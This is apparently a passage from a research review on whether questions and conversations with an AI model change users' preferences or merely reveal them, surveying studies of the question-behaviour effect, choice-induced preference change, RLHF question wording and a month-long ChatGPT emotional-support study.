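Some experiments could separate the value of information from the value of control because the experimenters had written the users' preferences and the rules for changing them. The realism of simulated users therefore matters, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines a tendency of language models to slip back into behaving like an assistant when told to play a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulated user affects how well a trained assistant works with real people.

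A simulated customer that behaves like an assistant would probably answer questions more clearly and patiently than most people do, so tests with such customers would overstate what a question is worth. It might also accept suggestions too readily, in which case the tests would overstate how easily a question can change a real customer's mind.

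## What experiments on people show about questions and preferences

Researchers have to run experiments on people to learn whether a question changes what a real customer wants and by how much. In the two-decision diagram, this effect is the arrow from the question to the later preference, θ1.

### Questions that change what people do

Much of the evidence concerns the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about an action changes how likely they are to take it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which students answered questions about whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, 26 per cent of them reported exercising, compared with 14 per cent of students who hadn't answered the questions.

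Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests that compared people who had stated an intention or predicted their own behaviour with people who had not. The tests covered almost 55,000 people, and the average effect on behaviour was d = 0.24, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. An effect of this size would raise the share of people who take an action from half to about 60 per cent.

This average is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect. In the data from Wood and colleagues, smaller and less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with null results were missing. Adding 18 estimated missing results lowered the average to 0.15, or about 56 per cent in the same example.

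The size of the effect also depended on the setting. It was 0.34 for consumer choices, 0.19 for actions that help others, such as giving blood, and indistinguishable from zero for risky or undesirable behaviour. It was 0.31 among students but 0.12 among other people, and it faded with time after the question. The effect on holiday bookings could be fairly large because they are consumer choices, or small because most people who book holidays aren't students taking part in a study.

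### Smaller estimates from randomised trials

Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, reviewed only health trials that randomly assigned people to answer questions or not. An earlier review of 33 such trials had found an effect size of 0.09. Miles and colleagues added ten newer trials, and the estimate fell to 0.06. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 50 per cent to a little over 52.

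Some of the newer trials were preregistered, meaning the researchers publicly recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave a disappointing result unpublished. The six preregistered trials together showed no effect. The largest trial in the review, with nearly 40,000 people, added a questionnaire to a letter about bowel cancer screening and also found no effect.

| Evidence | Number of tests or trials | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
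|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all behaviour | 116 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| The same, corrected for missing studies | 116 + 18 estimated | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| The same, health behaviour only | 37 | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.40 |
| Miles and colleagues, randomised health trials | 43 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| The same, not preregistered | 37 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| The same, preregistered | 6 | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

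Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent, but say that publication bias might account for it. The preregistered trials are better evidence, but there are only six, they cover different behaviours, and their results vary widely. These trials make a large general effect very unlikely, but they do not rule out an effect for particular questions. The largest effect that Miles and colleagues report for a single behaviour, 0.50 for flossing, comes from two studies with about 160 people in total.

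Researchers also disagree about how useful the effect is. Wood and colleagues thought that it could be valuable for public health. In a commentary also titled *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (2016), Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta object that Wood and colleagues included non-randomised studies and did not formally assess the risk of bias. Rodrigues and colleagues had written the earlier health review, and when they re-sorted its trials into Wood and colleagues' categories, the effect for health behaviour rose from 0.09 to 0.14. This is still about half of the 0.29 that Wood and colleagues found, so the choice of categories explains only part of the gap. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the effect may matter more as a source of error in research, especially in laboratory studies of students. For public health, they want to know whether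 a questionnaire changes behaviour more than a simple reminder does.

### Behaviour can change while preference does not

A questionnaire can change what people do without changing what they want. For example, it may remind someone who already wants a flu vaccination to book one. In a causal diagram, one path would run from the question straight to behaviour and another would run through the preference, θ1. Assigning the question at random measures the combined effect of both paths, but doesn't show how much of it passes through θ1.

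Several of the proposed explanations involve no change of preference. One is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, so people act on it more consistently. In some studies, people with favourable attitudes became more likely to act after the question, and in others, people with unfavourable attitudes became less likely to. If this is right, a question makes people's behaviour better evidence of a preference they already had. Another is that a question makes people notice the gap between how they behave and how they think they should. A third is that imagining an action makes it feel more likely.

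Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the three. Their index of how easily attitudes came to mind was related to the size of the effect but explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation between studies. This was a weak test, though, because for most of these factors the reviewers used descriptions of the studies to estimate how participants had felt.

Even if the whole effect were a change of preference, it would be smaller than the effect of the leading question in the worked example, which converted half of the people who preferred the mountains. An effect of 0.24 corresponds to converting about a fifth of them, and an effect of 0.06 to about a twentieth. But most of the questions in these studies were plain ones about intentions or expectations, closer to the assistant's neutral question. They are evidence about whether any question is truly neutral, but they don't show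 how far a skilful persuader could shift preferences.

### When a choice only seems to change a preference

The assistant's neutral question asks for a choice between the coast and the mountains. Since a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, psychologists have tested whether choosing changes what people like. In his method, the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls, and psychologists call the total change the spread. The traditional explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of the item they rejected, so they adjust their tastes to match their choice.

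Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that a spread can appear even when nobody's tastes have changed. Suppose a group of customers all rate the coast and the mountains 7 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, and half of the customers actually like the coast at 7.5 and the mountains at 6.5, while the other half feel the reverse. Everyone then chooses the holiday they prefer. If the second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen holiday gets 7.5 and the rejected one 6.5. This one-point spread appears without any change in taste, because the choice revealed a difference that the first ratings missed.

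Chen and Risen make the same point about an experiment in which Egan, Santos and Bloom gave choices to four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The logic is easiest to follow with fruit. A child likes an apple, a banana and a cherry about equally, chooses the apple over the banana, and then has to choose between the banana and the cherry. If choosing the apple had no effect on the child's tastes, it may seem that the child should pick the banana half the time. But there are six possible orders of preference, and only three of them put the apple above the banana:

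- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The cherry beats the banana in two of the three possible rankings, so a child whose tastes never change should pick the banana about a third of the time. Of the children tested, 37 per cent picked the item they had earlier rejected. Egan and colleagues compared this with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting something makes children like it less.

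Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that stable preferences can produce a positive spread. Suppose someone first rates the coast α points above the mountains, and let G be the coast's rating minus the mountains' rating the second time. The spread is G − α for people who chose the coast and α − G for people who chose the mountains. Chen and Risen assume that if preferences are stable, G averages α over everyone. People who chose the coast probably like it more than the others do, so G averages more than α for them and less than α for those who chose the mountains. The average spread is then positive in both groups.

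Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. One weak step is the claim that G averages α. Part of any gap between the first ratings is usually noise, so the gap tends to shrink in the second ratings even without a choice. The customers who gave both holidays a 7 had no gap to shrink, so their example still shows how the artefact arises.

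Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this with simulated people whose true preferences never changed. A spread appeared when these people chose between items with equal ratings, but there was hardly any when they chose between an item they liked and one they disliked. Researchers had often compared hard choices with easy ones as a check, because the traditional theory predicts more discomfort, and so more preference change, after a hard choice. The simulation produced the same difference with fixed preferences, so researchers can't use this check to distinguish the two explanations.

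The more random people's choices are, the less the artefact matters. Sagarin and Skowronski made this point in reply to Chen and Risen's objection, according to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells. In the holiday example, if customers chose the holiday they preferred only three times in four, the artificial spread would fall from one point to half a point.

### How corrected experiments separate the two

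Chen and Risen measured the artefact in their own experiments and subtracted it. Participants ranked 15 art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them between the two rankings and half after the second. A choice made after the second ranking can't have affected it, just as no message can change θ0. Any spread in that group therefore comes from the information in the choice, and any extra spread in the other group is an estimate of the choice's influence.

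| Experiment | Spread when the choice came between the rankings | Spread when the choice came after both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 students, with a small chance of receiving the chosen print | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| 100 students, certain to receive the chosen print | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, about four fifths of the apparent change also appeared in people who had not yet made the choice, and chance could easily have produced the rest. In the second, about half did, and the remaining difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

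Another approach is to use choices that can't reveal existing preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, which their existing tastes couldn't guide. In a control condition, a computer chose for them. Ratings still changed after the blind choices, and the change couldn't have come from those choices revealing what people already liked.

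Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had corrected for the problem. The average effect was 0.40, and they found no sign that publication bias explained it. So choices do appear to change preferences, although Chen and Risen were right that the old method couldn't show this. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. *Does choice change preferences?*, which describes a large preregistered test, lists unreliable measures of preference, hypothetical choices and deception among the common weaknesses of earlier studies. The experiments also typically use pairs of items that people like about equally, and preferences change most easily when they are weak.

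If choosing strengthens a preference, even a neutral question from the assistant may have some influence on the preference it asks about. A customer who says they slightly prefer the coast may come to like the coast a little more and the mountains a little less, as in the earlier case where a message amplifies existing tastes. The customer still wants the coast, so this year's booking is the same. But over many years of such questions, a slight preference could become a strong one, and the assistant's records would look as if it had always been strong.

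The same experiments suggest how a travel agency could test whether its assistant's question changes customers' tastes or only reveals them. The agency could ask a random half of its customers the question before surveying their tastes, and the other half afterwards. Comparing the survey ratings of customers who gave the same answer would show how much the question changed their tastes, provided that taking the survey first didn't alter the answers. The comparison is needed because people who say "the coast" and later rate it highly may have preferred it all along.

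### Wording that changes answers but not values

Wording can also change what people say without changing what they value. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. The finding alone doesn't show whether the wording changed their values or only how they expressed them.

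In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving people the values themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs or behaviours, and an algorithm infers from their answers what to reward. The algorithm has to assume how people turn their values into answers. If that assumption is wrong, it will learn the wrong reward even from people who answer honestly.

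In the experiments, participants compared short clips of a vehicle driving across a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for every move, gained 1 for every coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules before they compared any clips. Suppose the vehicle drives three squares away from the goal and collects three coins in one clip, and drives three squares towards the goal and collects nothing in another. The first clip scores 0 and the second −3. But the first vehicle now needs six more moves than the second to reach the goal, and it gained only three coins, so the second vehicle is driving better. Someone who understood the rules perfectly could reasonably choose either clip, depending on what they took the question to mean.

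Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the control.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to draw attention to the points scored in the clip.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to draw attention to how far the driving fell short of the best possible.

Nine people answered each version. The question about immediate outcomes moved answers towards the intended standard by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making also moved them that way, but not significantly. With both questions, the algorithm learned a reward that led to near-optimal driving more often than with the control question, so in this experiment a question that influenced answers gave the algorithm better information.

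A follow-up experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and ten people answered each version of the question. One version, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider where the vehicle would end up as well as the points in the clip. Its only significant effect was an unintended shift towards judging the quality of the decisions. With groups this small, the result may not hold up, but it suggests that designers can't reliably predict what a small change of wording will do.

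In the two-decision diagram, these questions acted on the arrow to the answer and not on the arrow to θ1, because the experiment fixed what counted as valuable. The two effects can't be separated this way for a holiday, because nobody can teach customers a scoring rule for their own tastes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI system would learn from them. These people may have been trying to shape the system, even though their own tastes hadn't changed.

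### A month of conversations with an AI

The experiments above used single questions or choices. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants ticked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick more than one option, such as both an AI and a human.

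| Assigned topic | Ticked AI, day 1 | Ticked AI, day 28 | Ticked a human, day 1 | Ticked a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. Both groups used the same chatbot for the same length of time, so familiarity with AI alone can't easily explain the difference. Most people in the personal group still said at the end that they would choose a human, and the study did not measure whom they actually turned to.

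The first column raises a doubt about the comparison between groups, because 31.6 per cent of the personal group chose AI before the conversations could have had any effect, against 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. If the three groups had about 330 people each, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Uneven dropout might explain it. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to quit if they had to do it every day. Those who stayed would then be unusually open to AI, and perhaps more likely to grow to like it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting preferences, but no adjustment can show how the people who left would have changed.

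Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments in which dropout was a smaller problem. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. They were then assigned, largely at random and regardless of their choice, to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Because participants' choices didn't determine whom they talked to, Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply, and the gap is good evidence that the conversation influenced what they would choose next.

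However, most of that influence seems to have been towards preferring a human. Based on the group sizes Shi and colleagues report, about 68 per cent of the people who talked to the AI had wanted an AI beforehand, so the share who wanted one barely rose. Among those who talked to a person, that share fell from about 62 per cent to 45.5 per cent. Without a third group that talked to nobody, it is hard to say how much either conversation changed preferences, but the experiments don't show that five minutes with an AI drew many people towards it overall.

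The change may also have been in people's beliefs rather than their tastes. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. They may have wanted a good listener all along and learned that the AI was a better one than they had thought. Neither the laboratory experiments nor the month-long study can distinguish a new taste from a corrected belief.

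Shi and colleagues also tested whether 13 behaviours in the month's conversations predicted people's final preferences. Twelve were associated with a greater likelihood of choosing AI and a smaller likelihood of choosing a human. These included the AI asking personal questions, the AI validating people's feelings and people sharing their problems. The thirteenth, the AI asking for personal information, predicted neither.

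Personal questions may not have caused the shift. People who were already drawn to AI may have told it more about themselves, and so received more questions and more sympathy. Adjusting for the box each person ticked on the first day doesn't remove this problem, because the tick is only a rough measure of how they feel, and the conversation may reveal what it misses. To solve this free-choice problem, researchers would have to assign the behaviour at random, for example by having the AI ask personal questions in some people's conversations but not in others.
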